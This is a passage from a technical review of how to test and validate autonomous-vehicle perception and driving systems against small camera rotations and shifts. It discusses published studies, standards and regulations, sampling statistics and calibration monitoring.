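2. Shorten the time for which the car is hidden, for as long as the collision still happens.
3. Replace some of the missed detections with slightly misplaced ones, and keep the change if the detection score rises and the vehicle still crashes.

For a left turn across oncoming traffic, the second step left 48 missed detections. The third reduced this to one, with an average position error of 6 centimetres and an average heading error of about two degrees. The NDS for this run was 0.98 out of 1. Two missed detections and an average position error of 21 centimetres were enough to cause a collision while overtaking a parked car. Following another car was much harder to disrupt. Even the sequence with the fewest missed detections had 63, plus position errors of 55 centimetres.

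NDS weights all cars equally, so a few errors among hundreds of correct detections barely change the score. The search placed its errors where they did the most damage, on the car about to be hit, shortly before the impact. Some of the position errors also drifted in a consistent direction over successive frames. A tracker smooths out random jitter but follows a steady drift, because the drift looks like real movement.

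The collisions depended on precise timing, and small random changes to the errors usually prevented them. This explains why random sampling had found none. The study shows that a high score does not rule out a crash, but it does not show how often such crashes would happen. It also did not test the error a rotated camera would cause, which is the same in every frame.

### Should the steering stay the same?

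The first work on how shifted or rotated images affect driving decisions tested networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. Nobody has recorded the right steering angle for a photograph that software has rotated, so *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that checks a relation between two outputs when the correct output is unknown. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of x can still check that a program gives the same result for x and 180° − x.

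For driving, Tian and colleagues assumed that small changes to an image should hardly change the steering. They accept the network's answer θₜ for a changed image if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ̂ is the human driver's steering angle for the original image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unchanged images, and λ sets the tolerance. A network that steers badly on ordinary images therefore gets an easier test.

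With λ = 1, the test accepts steering errors of about six degrees from a network called Chauffeur. Tian and colleagues scale the largest steering angle in the data, 25 degrees, to 1, and on that scale Chauffeur's MSE of 0.06 corresponds to a typical error of about six degrees. An error of that size held for one second at 50 km/h would move a car more than three metres sideways.

Tian and colleagues rotated images by 3 to 30 degrees, shifted them by 10 to 100 pixels both horizontally and vertically, sheared them, and enlarged them by factors of 1.5 to 6. Their tool found thousands of errors in three networks from a public steering competition, though this total also includes errors under rain, fog and blur. All the images were recordings, and no car or simulator acted on the networks' outputs.

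A 30-degree rotation may call for different steering, so to avoid false alarms, DeepTest reports errors only for image changes that leave the network's average error close to its original value. This filter can also hide serious faults. If a three-degree rotation caused steering errors on nearly every image, the average error would rise sharply and the test would discard that rotation.

The assumption can fail for small movements too. Suppose the road appears one degree further to the right than before. If the camera has turned one degree to the left in its mount while the car drives straight, the steering should not change. If the whole car has turned one degree to the left, it should steer back to the right. The images in the two cases are the same, except for any visible part of the bonnet.

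A network that receives a single image cannot distinguish a turned camera from a turned car, so it cannot give the right answer in both cases. If developers trained it to ignore every sideways shift, it would pass the test but stop correcting the car's heading. A sequence of images contains more information, because the scene appears to expand from the point the car is moving towards. A network could use this to tell the two cases apart.

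A few degrees of roll suit the test better because they barely move the far end of a straight road in the image. Some other changes alter the correct steering in a known way. For example, mirroring an image from left to right should reverse the sign of the steering angle.

### Driving on shifted images in simulation

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 types of image perturbation from the literature and kept 32. They tested SegFormer, which labels every pixel of a street scene, on recorded images. They also ran a closed-loop test of a system that uses the steering network DAVE-2 to keep a car in its lane and control its speed. This system drove on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Donkey Car models a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car.

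Five of the 38 types were rotation, translation, scaling, shear and reflection. Lambertenghi and colleagues rejected rotation, shear and reflection because these can make an image unusable, giving a 180-degree rotation as an example. A one-degree rotation does not have this problem, but they excluded it too. For SegFormer they left out all five types because the correct labels would have to move with the image. Software can move a label map with the image, much as Manfredi and Wang moved their detectors' boxes, so this gap was avoidable.

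The table gives the percentage of runs that the lane-keeping system completed, from 50 runs per simulator at five strengths.

| Change to the image | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Translation | 20 | 64 |
| Scaling | 70 | 46 |
| Elastic distortion | 98 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 86 | 98 |

In Udacity, no change caused more failures than translation. The car left the road in 29 runs and ran out of time in 11. Even in the runs it completed, a measure of weaving rose from 2.8% to 22.2%. The difference between the simulators may come from their physics, since Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car uses a simpler model of motion. Each simulator also had its own trained version of the network.

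Elastic distortion moves each pixel by a random amount, so the displacements largely cancel out across the image, whereas translation moves every pixel the same way in every frame. The contrast fits the argument that steady errors do more harm than random ones, although the two changes were not matched in size. Some failures under translation may also be correct responses to a misleading image. When a road scene shifts sideways, the car seems to be off course, and a network that steers to correct this will leave the road.

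The benchmark does not state the shifts in pixels. In *PerturbationDrive*, which describes the testing software, Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2025) report that they increased each change until a person could no longer reliably interpret the scene, took the strength just below that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. The weakest shift is therefore roughly a fifth of the largest one at which a person can still understand the scene, which is far larger than the one-pixel movements that people overlook.

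Lambertenghi and colleagues criticise DeepTest for using rotations, translations and shears that do not correspond to realistic driving. The criticism is fair for a rotation of 30 degrees but not for one or two degrees, which a loose camera mount could cause. PerturbationDrive already implements rotation and translation and works with CARLA, so running the missing small-angle test would require little new software.

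### Disturbing the sensors of a road car

In a follow-up study, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) moved these tests to a public road. Software altered the sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre stretch with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings.

The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a network similar to DAVE-2 that turns camera images into steering commands. The other used lidar and had separate modules for finding obstacles, planning a path and following it. The researchers first applied 41 camera perturbations and 31 lidar perturbations to recorded data. They then ran the perturbations on the car's computers and excluded those that took longer than 33 milliseconds per camera image or 200 milliseconds per lidar scan. They used the rest in 119 test drives.

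Few of these perturbations were geometric. The camera set included elastic distortion but no rotation or translation of the image. Elastic distortion had the smallest effect of all the camera changes on recorded data, and the car completed the route at the highest strength. The lidar set included rotation, scaling and shear, but these took up to 287 milliseconds and were not used in the driving tests. The only geometric lidar change left for those tests was spatial misalignment, which moves the points as a rigid block. The paper gives no angle or distance for it.

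The table compares results on recorded data with results on the road. For the camera, the offline score is the average squared change in steering, where lower is better. For lidar, it is the average percentage of detections that survived, where higher is better.

| Sensor and perturbation | Offline score | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at highest strength |
| Camera, glass blur | 0.23 | Oversteered at the three highest of five strengths |
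| Camera, high-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision at highest strength |
| Camera, elastic distortion | 0.01 | Completed at highest strength |
| Lidar, random thinning | 74% | Completed at highest strength |
| Lidar, spatial misalignment | 84% | Failed at all three strengths |
| Lidar, impulse noise | 96% | Failed at all three strengths |

Thinning the lidar points removed a quarter of the detections but caused no driving failures. Misalignment removed fewer detections, yet the car failed at every strength, colliding at the two lower ones and steering too little in a curve at the highest. A planner can still avoid a parked car that the system occasionally misses, but it will plan a path too close to one that appears in the wrong place. Impulse noise does not fit this pattern, since it hardly affected the detections and still caused failures at every strength.

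Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that brief gaps in detection explain such cases. During the drives, parked cars vanished and reappeared between successive frames, although the system detected nearby vehicles in at least 94% of frames on average in successful runs. They suggest that even a short gap can cause a collision and repeated gaps can keep the planner from settling on a path. A gap does little harm if the tracker retains the object and the car has room to stop, but these safeguards are less reliable when the car is steering closely around parked vehicles, as it was here.

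The camera system failed in more varied ways than the lidar system, where most failures were collisions. With some perturbations, the steering swung so wildly that the drive could not begin. With others, the car turned too little or too much in a curve, or hit a parked car late in the route.

Across all the camera tests, the offline steering error had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road, where 1 means identical rankings. But none of the five worst cases offline was among the five worst on the road. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, and for errors in the position of detected objects it was only 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance. The study took place on one street and reports a single outcome for each perturbation and strength. Some of the mismatch may therefore be luck, since a car that narrowly passes a parked vehicle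 on one drive might hit it on the next.

The researchers also retrained the camera network with one perturbed copy of each training image. They then tested the original and retrained networks on three drives each in normal conditions, on wet ground, with mud on the windscreen, in low sun and with raindrops. The retrained network completed all 15 drives. The original completed all three in normal conditions but only one of the other 12. Retraining therefore helped a lot under real disturbances, even though the artificial perturbations only loosely resembled many of them. However, the training data contained no shifted or rotated images, and nobody turned the camera, so the result does not show that such training helps with a loose mount.

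### End-to-end driving with a moved camera

Closed-loop tests of end-to-end systems with a slightly turned camera are hard to find. Hashimoto and colleagues report that Stelzer and co-authors tested end-to-end models in CARLA and found that they drove worse when the sensor arrangement differed from the one used in training, and that training on several arrangements helped. That study concerned whole sensor layouts, as when a developer moves a model to another type of car. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) isolates the effect of the camera well by rendering identical CARLA scenes with cameras in different positions and orientations, but it compares only perception, not driving.

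*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four vision-language models drive a real Toyota Corolla through a course of cones in a car park, with up to three attempts each. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. The study did not test the effect of camera position, and with only one success in at most 12 attempts, a test of this kind could not reveal the effect of a one-degree tilt.

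The most detailed figures on camera pitch come from the open-loop tests by Hashimoto and colleagues, who compared planners on nuScenes scenes re-rendered from new viewpoints. The tests measure the average distance between the path a planner predicts and the path the human driver took. They also measure the percentage of predicted paths that would have hit something, assuming other road users moved as they did in the recording.

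| Planner | Path error in metres: original / +5° / −10° | Collisions in %: original / +5° / −10° |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no camera) | 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.19 / 0.19 / 0.19 |
| VAD | 0.72 / 0.68 / 1.02 | 0.22 / 0.28 / 0.88 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 / 0.66 / 0.96 | 0.08 / 0.15 / 0.23 |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.06 / 0.06 / 0.11 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 / 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.48 / 0.36 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.49 / 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.32 / 0.30 / 0.21 |

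VR-Drive, which was trained on images rendered from many random camera positions, performed best among the planners that use cameras. Hashimoto and colleagues instead gave World4Drive extra features from a network that estimates 3D structure. This reduced the path error at +5 degrees but not at −10. Both angles are much larger than a slightly loose mount would cause, and five degrees shifts the network's input image by about 40 pixels.

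A lower path error does not always come with a lower collision rate. At +5 degrees, VAD's path moved slightly closer to the human driver's, but its collision rate rose. AD-MLP, which predicts the path from the car's recent motion and receives no images, had the lowest path error in every condition. On recorded drives, continuing as before is usually close to what the driver did. In closed loop, AD-MLP could not detect a pedestrian stepping into the road.

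## What safety validation should test

Carmakers cannot test every camera angle in every scene, so they have to decide which movements a car must tolerate, how much its output may change and how much evidence is enough. Current standards and regulations leave most of these decisions to them.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even when no component has failed, such as a detector losing a pedestrian when the image shifts by one pixel. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. All three leave developers to identify which disturbances matter for their system.

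The ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, applies to neural networks of every kind and mentions rotation. Part 1 (2021) includes vibration and rotation in an annex of example image perturbations. Part 2 (2023), which covers mathematical proofs, gives the example of a classifier that must still label a picture of a car as a car after any rotation within five degrees. That figure only illustrates how to write such a requirement and is not a limit that driving cameras have to meet. Part 3 (2025), a draft on statistical methods, gives invariance to rotation as an example of stability.

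The series is stricter about procedure. Under the draft of part 3, developers specify the perturbations, with their intensity and a justification, and set the pass thresholds before they test. They test each perturbation separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, such as a tilted camera in rain. Once the system is in use, they regularly repeat the assessment on new data, more often where the risk is higher.

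A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. According to the summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after sale.

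Both texts rely on such processes more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative in a session recorded in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that the global regulation does not prescribe a single performance metric. Officials were still drafting guidance on what evidence to provide and planned to submit it in September 2026, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Safety validation will therefore probably address a slightly tilted camera only if the manufacturer's hazard analysis includes it or an assessor asks about it.

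UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible. It sets some numerical limits for the car's motion. For example, the system must keep the car from drifting over a lane marking at sideways accelerations up to a value the manufacturer chooses, which may not exceed 3 m/s². For perception, it requires the manufacturer to describe the system's detection capabilities in detail. It defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise an object, allowing for how its sensing components deteriorate over the vehicle's lifetime. A camera slowly working loose would arguably count as such deterioration.

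A regulation could require every manufacturer to state the range of angles it tested and the measurements it based that range on. Setting one angle for all cars would make little sense, because a degree of rotation moves the image by a different number of pixels in each camera and network.

### Deriving the range from measurements

The aircraft landing study by Theau and Ducoffe bases its range of test angles on physical causes. Rolls of up to 5 degrees represent ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, which the system must withstand. Rolls of 10 to 15 degrees represent heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres, and rolls of 20 to 30 degrees represent extreme conditions such as severe wind shear. The range ends at 30 degrees because airliners rarely bank more than that.

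A carmaker can do the same by measuring how far the cameras on cars in use have turned from their stored angles. If it measures 299 randomly chosen cars, it can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the fleet is no more misaligned than the worst car in the sample, because the probability that all 299 come from the best-aligned 99% is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. Covering 99.9% of the fleet with the same confidence takes 2,995 cars. The sample has to include old cars and cars with replaced windscreens in the same proportions as the fleet, or it will underestimate the range of misalignment.

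The carmaker also needs to know how long each misalignment lasts. Vibration changes the angle from frame to frame, so a test should replay recorded vibration. To simulate a badly seated bracket, the test should hold one angle for the whole drive. Both tests should leave the stored calibration unchanged unless the car would have updated it.

The size of the steps between tested angles matters as much as the range. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a one-degree step moves the image by about 17.5 pixels, so a network with a combined stride of 16 can go through a full cycle of good and bad positions between two tests. A step of 0.01 degrees moves the image by about 0.17 pixels, which is small enough to show sub-pixel effects.

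The carmaker has to decide how much camera misalignment to include in the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the developer intends the system to operate. If many cars will drive with cameras half a degree off, the ODD should include that misalignment, and the car has to drive safely with it. For larger misalignments outside the ODD, the car may only need to detect the problem and stop using the camera or the driving function.

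### Ranges based on human perception

Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, propose a different source for the range. A perception network should tolerate every change that would not alter what a person perceives. Their method has three steps:

1. Use studies of human vision to find the kinds of change that do not affect people's perception.
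2. Write each kind of change as a mathematical transformation with adjustable parameters.
3. Search for the largest parameter values at which a person's perception would still not change.

Asking people about every image would be slow, so step 3 uses an image-quality metric instead. Hu and colleagues demonstrate this with random noise on a street photograph. Noise with a variance of up to 0.067 counted as invisible under their metric, VSNR. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the original.

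The proposal justifies a range that does not depend on any particular car, and it is hard to dispute the principle that if a person cannot see any difference between two images, a detector should not find a pedestrian in one and miss them in the other. But the demonstration shows how much depends on the metric. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 corresponds to typical changes of 26% of the full range, which people would surely notice.

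Metrics of this kind are even less suitable for shifts. Many of them compare pixels or small regions at the same position in both images, so, like pixel norms, they can rate an invisible shift as a large error. The resulting range could be far too narrow. A range based on experiments with people might be far too wide, since people can recognise a car in a photograph tilted by 30 degrees, a tilt no camera mount will cause.

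Recognising an object is also different from locating it. A person can identify a pedestrian in a slightly tilted picture but cannot tell from the picture whether a half-degree pitch error has changed the estimated distance from 50 metres to 71. If only the stored calibration is wrong, the image is unchanged, so human perception cannot set a limit on the error. The approach can therefore set a minimum requirement for recognition, but the ranges for position have to come from measurements of the car.

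### How much the output may change

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series distinguishes stability, which requires the output to stay the same, from sensitivity, which allows it to vary up to a threshold. It recommends stability criteria for decisions, such as a class label, and describes sensitivity criteria as especially suitable for numerical outputs. Hu and colleagues apply a similar distinction to each output of a detector. When an object shifts in the image, only the position of its box should change, not its class, the size of the box or the set of detected objects.

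Tests of camera roll need a slightly different rule, because an upright box around an object has to grow when the object tilts. If an object fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, one degree of roll widens the box to 40 cos 1° + 100 sin 1°, or 41.7 pixels. A test that required the width to stay the same would report a false error.

For a 3D system, the expected result also depends on the stored calibration. The table shows what a flawless network would produce after the camera turns.

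| Output | Calibration updated | Calibration out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Box in the image | Moves with the image | Moves with the image |
| Position relative to the car | Unchanged | Wrong by the angle of the error |
| Planned path | Unchanged | May be wrong, within a safe limit |

The driving task determines that limit. Suppose a planner keeps half a metre of extra space around pedestrians and the developer reserves 20 centimetres of it for other errors. The remaining 30 centimetres allow a yaw error of up to 0.34 degrees at 50 metres, or 0.86 degrees at 20 metres. If measurements show that cameras can turn by one degree, even a perfect network cannot meet the limit at 50 metres with the old calibration.

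The developer can then split the requirement in two. The network must keep detecting the pedestrian at every angle up to one degree, and another part of the system must detect and correct a calibration error before it reaches 0.34 degrees. One overall score would not show which of the two had failed.

The draft of part 3 describes two ways to score such tests, by the drop in average performance or by the share of individual tests that fail. The second is safer for small shifts because an average can hide errors that cancel out, as when Qwen3-VL's answers flipped in both directions with hardly any change in accuracy. Developers can also use the second method on unlabelled recordings, but they still need some labelled scenes to find objects that the detector always misses.

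### What random angles miss

Suppose a detector loses a pedestrian only when the camera's angle falls within a band 0.01 degrees wide, somewhere in a range of 4 degrees. A random angle hits this band with a probability of 0.01/4, or 0.25%, so n random angles all miss it with a probability of

(1 − 0.0025)ⁿ.

If a perception error occurs only in a band of angles 0.01 degrees wide within a 4-degree range, a test of 100 random angles misses it 78% of the time. A test of 775 random angles, the number of combinations in the grid of Engstrom and colleagues, misses it 14% of the time. A 95% chance of finding the error takes 1,197 random angles. A regular grid of 400 angles, spaced 0.01 degrees apart, would be certain to find it, but the tester would have to know the width of the band in advance. Covering roll, pitch and yaw together at the same spacing takes 64 million combinations.

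If the detector passes at all n randomly chosen angles, then with 95% confidence the share of failing angles is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 angles, this bound is 3.0%, or 0.12 degrees of the range. For 775, it is 0.39%, or 0.015 degrees. Reporting the bound is more informative than reporting only that the detector passed.

Real tests use many images, which makes random sampling more likely to reveal a weakness but no better at measuring the worst case. Suppose each of 1,000 images has one band of rotation angles that causes errors, covering 0.25% of the tested range and located at a different angle in each image. Testing 100 random angles per image would find an error on about 221 images. The developer would learn of the weakness but would estimate worst-case accuracy at about 78%, when it is actually zero. The estimate of the average error rate would be accurate, with about 250 errors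 in 100,000 trials.

Random sampling measures how often errors occur under typical movements, and a search algorithm looks for the angles that random sampling misses. When either method finds an error, the tester can test angles on both sides of it in very small steps to measure how wide the range of failing angles is. A wide range matters more than a narrow one because more cameras will have an angle inside it.

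The draft of part 3 also describes rare-event methods, which estimate very small failure probabilities. In multilevel splitting, the tester starts with random disturbances, keeps the 10% with the lowest detection confidence, generates variations of them and repeats. If it takes six such rounds to reach a failure, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Ordinary random testing would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one such failure. Multilevel splitting works only if confidence falls gradually as the disturbances approach a failure. If confidence stays high right up to the edge of a narrow band of failures, the rounds don't bring the test any closer to the band. The draft notes that such statistical approaches can explore the entire input space and find counterexamples but are not sound, meaning they cannot guarantee the absence of errors.

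### The worst angle or the usual ones?

One can object that an error confined to a band of 0.01 degrees hardly matters. A vibrating camera that moves evenly through the 4-degree range spends 0.25% of its time in that band. At ten frames per second, the system would miss the pedestrian in one frame every 40 seconds on average, and a tracker can fill in a single missed frame. In the earlier stop-sign example, the car had about 18 frames to spare on a dry road. If misses were independent, the probability of 18 in a row would be 0.0025¹⁸, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. On this view, testers should weight each angle by how often it occurs, because testing rare angles leaves less time for more common dangers.

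The objection is sound for vibration but not for a bent bracket, which holds the camera at one angle, so the misses are no longer independent. If 100,000 cars had cameras stuck at random angles in this range, about 250 of those angles would be inside the band. If the band stays at the same angle as the scene changes, those 250 cars will miss pedestrians in frame after frame. If the band moves to a different angle in every frame, each of the 100,000 cars will have an isolated miss about once every 400 frames. The average error rate is 0.25% in both cases.

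A smaller example shows which measure distinguishes them. A tester runs a detector on ten frames, each at ten camera angles, and the detector fails on each frame at exactly one angle. The table gives the share of failures by three measures.

| Where the frames fail | Average over all angles | Worst fixed angle for the drive | Worst angle for each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each at a different angle | 10% | 10% | 100% |
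| All at the same angle | 10% | 100% | 100% |

If a camera has slipped and stayed in its new position, the test should measure performance at the worst single angle, held fixed across all images. If the camera is vibrating, the average over angles is more realistic, provided that the test also records how many misses occur in a row. Most published searches choose a new worst angle for every image. Their results are a useful upper limit on the error rate, but no camera on a car would follow that sequence of angles.

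Frequency and duration still have to be combined with the consequences. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm per hour of driving is roughly

frequency × probability that the error lasts too long × probability of a collision × severity.

How long a perception error can safely last depends on the situation. Two seconds could be too long for a stop sign 50 metres ahead, as could a few frames when passing close to a parked car. An error that hides pedestrians for three seconds in one vehicle out of 100,000 may well deserve attention before one that misplaces parked cars by 10 centimetres in one vehicle out of 1,000. The chance of avoiding harm also depends on who is driving. UN Regulation No. 171 includes controllability, a measure of the probability that someone or something can still prevent harm after a hazardous condition occurs. An attentive driver can sometimes take over from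 an assistance system, but a driverless car has to rely on its own safeguards.

Supporters of worst-case testing can reply that nobody knows these probabilities well, and that a small mistake about the frequency of bent brackets changes the whole estimate. Large fleets also make rare events common. A million cars driving for an hour a day at ten frames per second process 36 billion frames, so an error that affects one frame in a billion would occur 36 times a day. When Sadeghi and colleagues searched for harmful detector errors, they found collisions in a system that had passed 100 random samples per scenario.

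Requiring a search to find no failures at all would probably rule out every current detector. A workable compromise is to list the failures that searches find and rank them by exposure, with cautious assumptions where data are missing. A developer who dismisses a failure as too rare should have to show how often the triggering angle occurs and that the error does not persist at that angle.

### From a failing angle to a driving test

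A serious failure on recorded images needs a closed-loop test, because a lost detection may not change how the vehicle drives, while even a small displacement may cause a crash. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series calls the corresponding requirement reachability. This requirement specifies states the vehicle must avoid, such as a collision, and is used to check whether the network's decisions can lead to those states from a given starting point.

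In simulation, the tester turns the virtual camera to the failing angle and leaves the stored calibration as it would be in the car. The tester then runs the same scene with the original and the turned camera and compares lane position, distance to other road users and when braking begins. Repeating the drive at slightly different speeds and angles shows whether a crash depends on exact timing, as many of the crashes found by Sadeghi and colleagues did.

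Simulators can turn a camera without interpolating an old image, but they may not reproduce one-pixel effects correctly, because these depend on how the lens blurs an edge, how the sensor combines colours and how the software compresses and resizes the picture. The draft global regulation contains requirements on the credibility of simulations, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A developer could check how well a simulator reproduces the effects of camera rotation by putting the real camera on a motorised mount in a parked car. Turning it from −2 to +2 degrees in steps of 0.01 degrees produces 401 pictures of the same scene, which takes less than seven minutes per axis at one picture per second. If the detector loses objects in the real pictures at angles where it does not lose them in simulation, the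 simulator is not good enough for this purpose.

A picture and its slightly shifted or rotated copy are close to what the draft of part 3 calls a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under test. Testers should run both on the same chip and software as the finished car. According to the draft, moving a network to different hardware can affect its numerical accuracy and robustness. A detection that barely passes its threshold on a development computer could fail after rounding on the car's chip.

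Testers can then run the most dangerous cases on a test track. A thin shim under one end of the camera bracket produces a realistic tilt, so the test needs little equipment. They should start with soft targets and low speeds, and repeat each drive, because one successful pass does not show how close the car came to hitting something.

### Monitoring calibration in service

A range that covers 99% of the fleet still leaves out 10,000 cars in a million. These cars have to detect their own misalignment, and current self-diagnosis may not be sensitive enough. DEKRA's *Correctly adjusted sensors essential for safety* (2023) reports that in driving tests of assistance systems, even very small sensor misalignments, below the level at which the car reported a fault, could cause a dangerous malfunction. DEKRA earns money from vehicle inspections, so it has an interest in such findings, but they are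 plausible because the position error caused by a given rotation grows with distance.

UN Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to describe the conditions beyond which an assistance system no longer works as intended, and to state which of these the system can detect. For any it cannot detect, they must justify why this does not affect safety. A misaligned camera fits this description well, so a regulator could reasonably ask for the smallest angle of misalignment that the car can detect.

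The alarm threshold has to leave room for the monitor's error. If driving is safe up to 0.34 degrees of rotation and the monitor is accurate to within 0.1 degrees, the threshold should be 0.24 degrees or less. The monitor also has to react in time. One that averages over five seconds can correct for a slowly bending bracket, but not for vibration or the first seconds after a knock.

False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If one car in 1,000 has a misaligned camera and a single check is correct 99% of the time, the monitor will raise about ten false alarms for each true one. Combining many checks on different roads reduces this number if their errors are independent, but the errors may share a cause, such as a long straight tunnel with few features for the software to compare. Validation should therefore test the monitor with known camera angles, just as it tests the detector.

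Monitoring also has to continue after a correction. Tests by Hashimoto and colleagues showed that a new calibration can be accurate and still differ from those the network was trained on, so a developer should test the detector with the corrected values too. A software update also requires a new search for failures, because the new version of the network may fail at different angles. The old list of failures is a good place to start.

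### What certificates, simulation and mileage can prove

In an overview of these methods, ISO/IEC observe that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee a system's performance, and that proofs usually require approximations because networks have so many inputs and parameters. A safety case therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence.

A certificate can rule out failures in the 0.01-degree band that random angles miss, but developers still need to sample scenes. Certificates are currently most practical for small components, such as a traffic-sign classifier, or for bounding how much a resizing step can change pixel values. Developers can also use them to estimate how many failures a search algorithm misses, by comparing the failures it finds with all those that exist in a network small enough to verify exactly. That estimate may not hold for a larger network, but it is better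 than assuming that the search finds everything.

Simulation can repeat the same scene, with a pedestrian stepping out at the same moment, at hundreds of camera angles, which is impossible in real traffic. It can also combine a camera tilt with darkness or rain without endangering anyone. However, a large number of simulated kilometres is little evidence of safety unless the developer has shown that the simulated camera responds to small movements as the real one does.

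Fleet mileage includes conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but it provides little evidence about rare misalignments. If a fleet drives 300 million kilometres without a certain kind of crash, its developer can be 95% confident that such crashes happen less than about once per 100 million kilometres. But if only one car in 1,000 has a misaligned camera and all cars drive equally far, misaligned cars covered just 300,000 of those kilometres. For those cars, the developer can be 95% confident only that such crashes happen less than about once per 100,000 kilometres.

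Fleet data becomes much more useful if cars record their estimated camera angles and how long each misalignment lasted. The carmaker can then compare error rates between well-aligned and misaligned cars, and replace the assumed frequencies of misalignment in its risk estimate with measured ones. If cameras in the fleet turn further than those in the first sample of cars, the tests have to cover larger angles.
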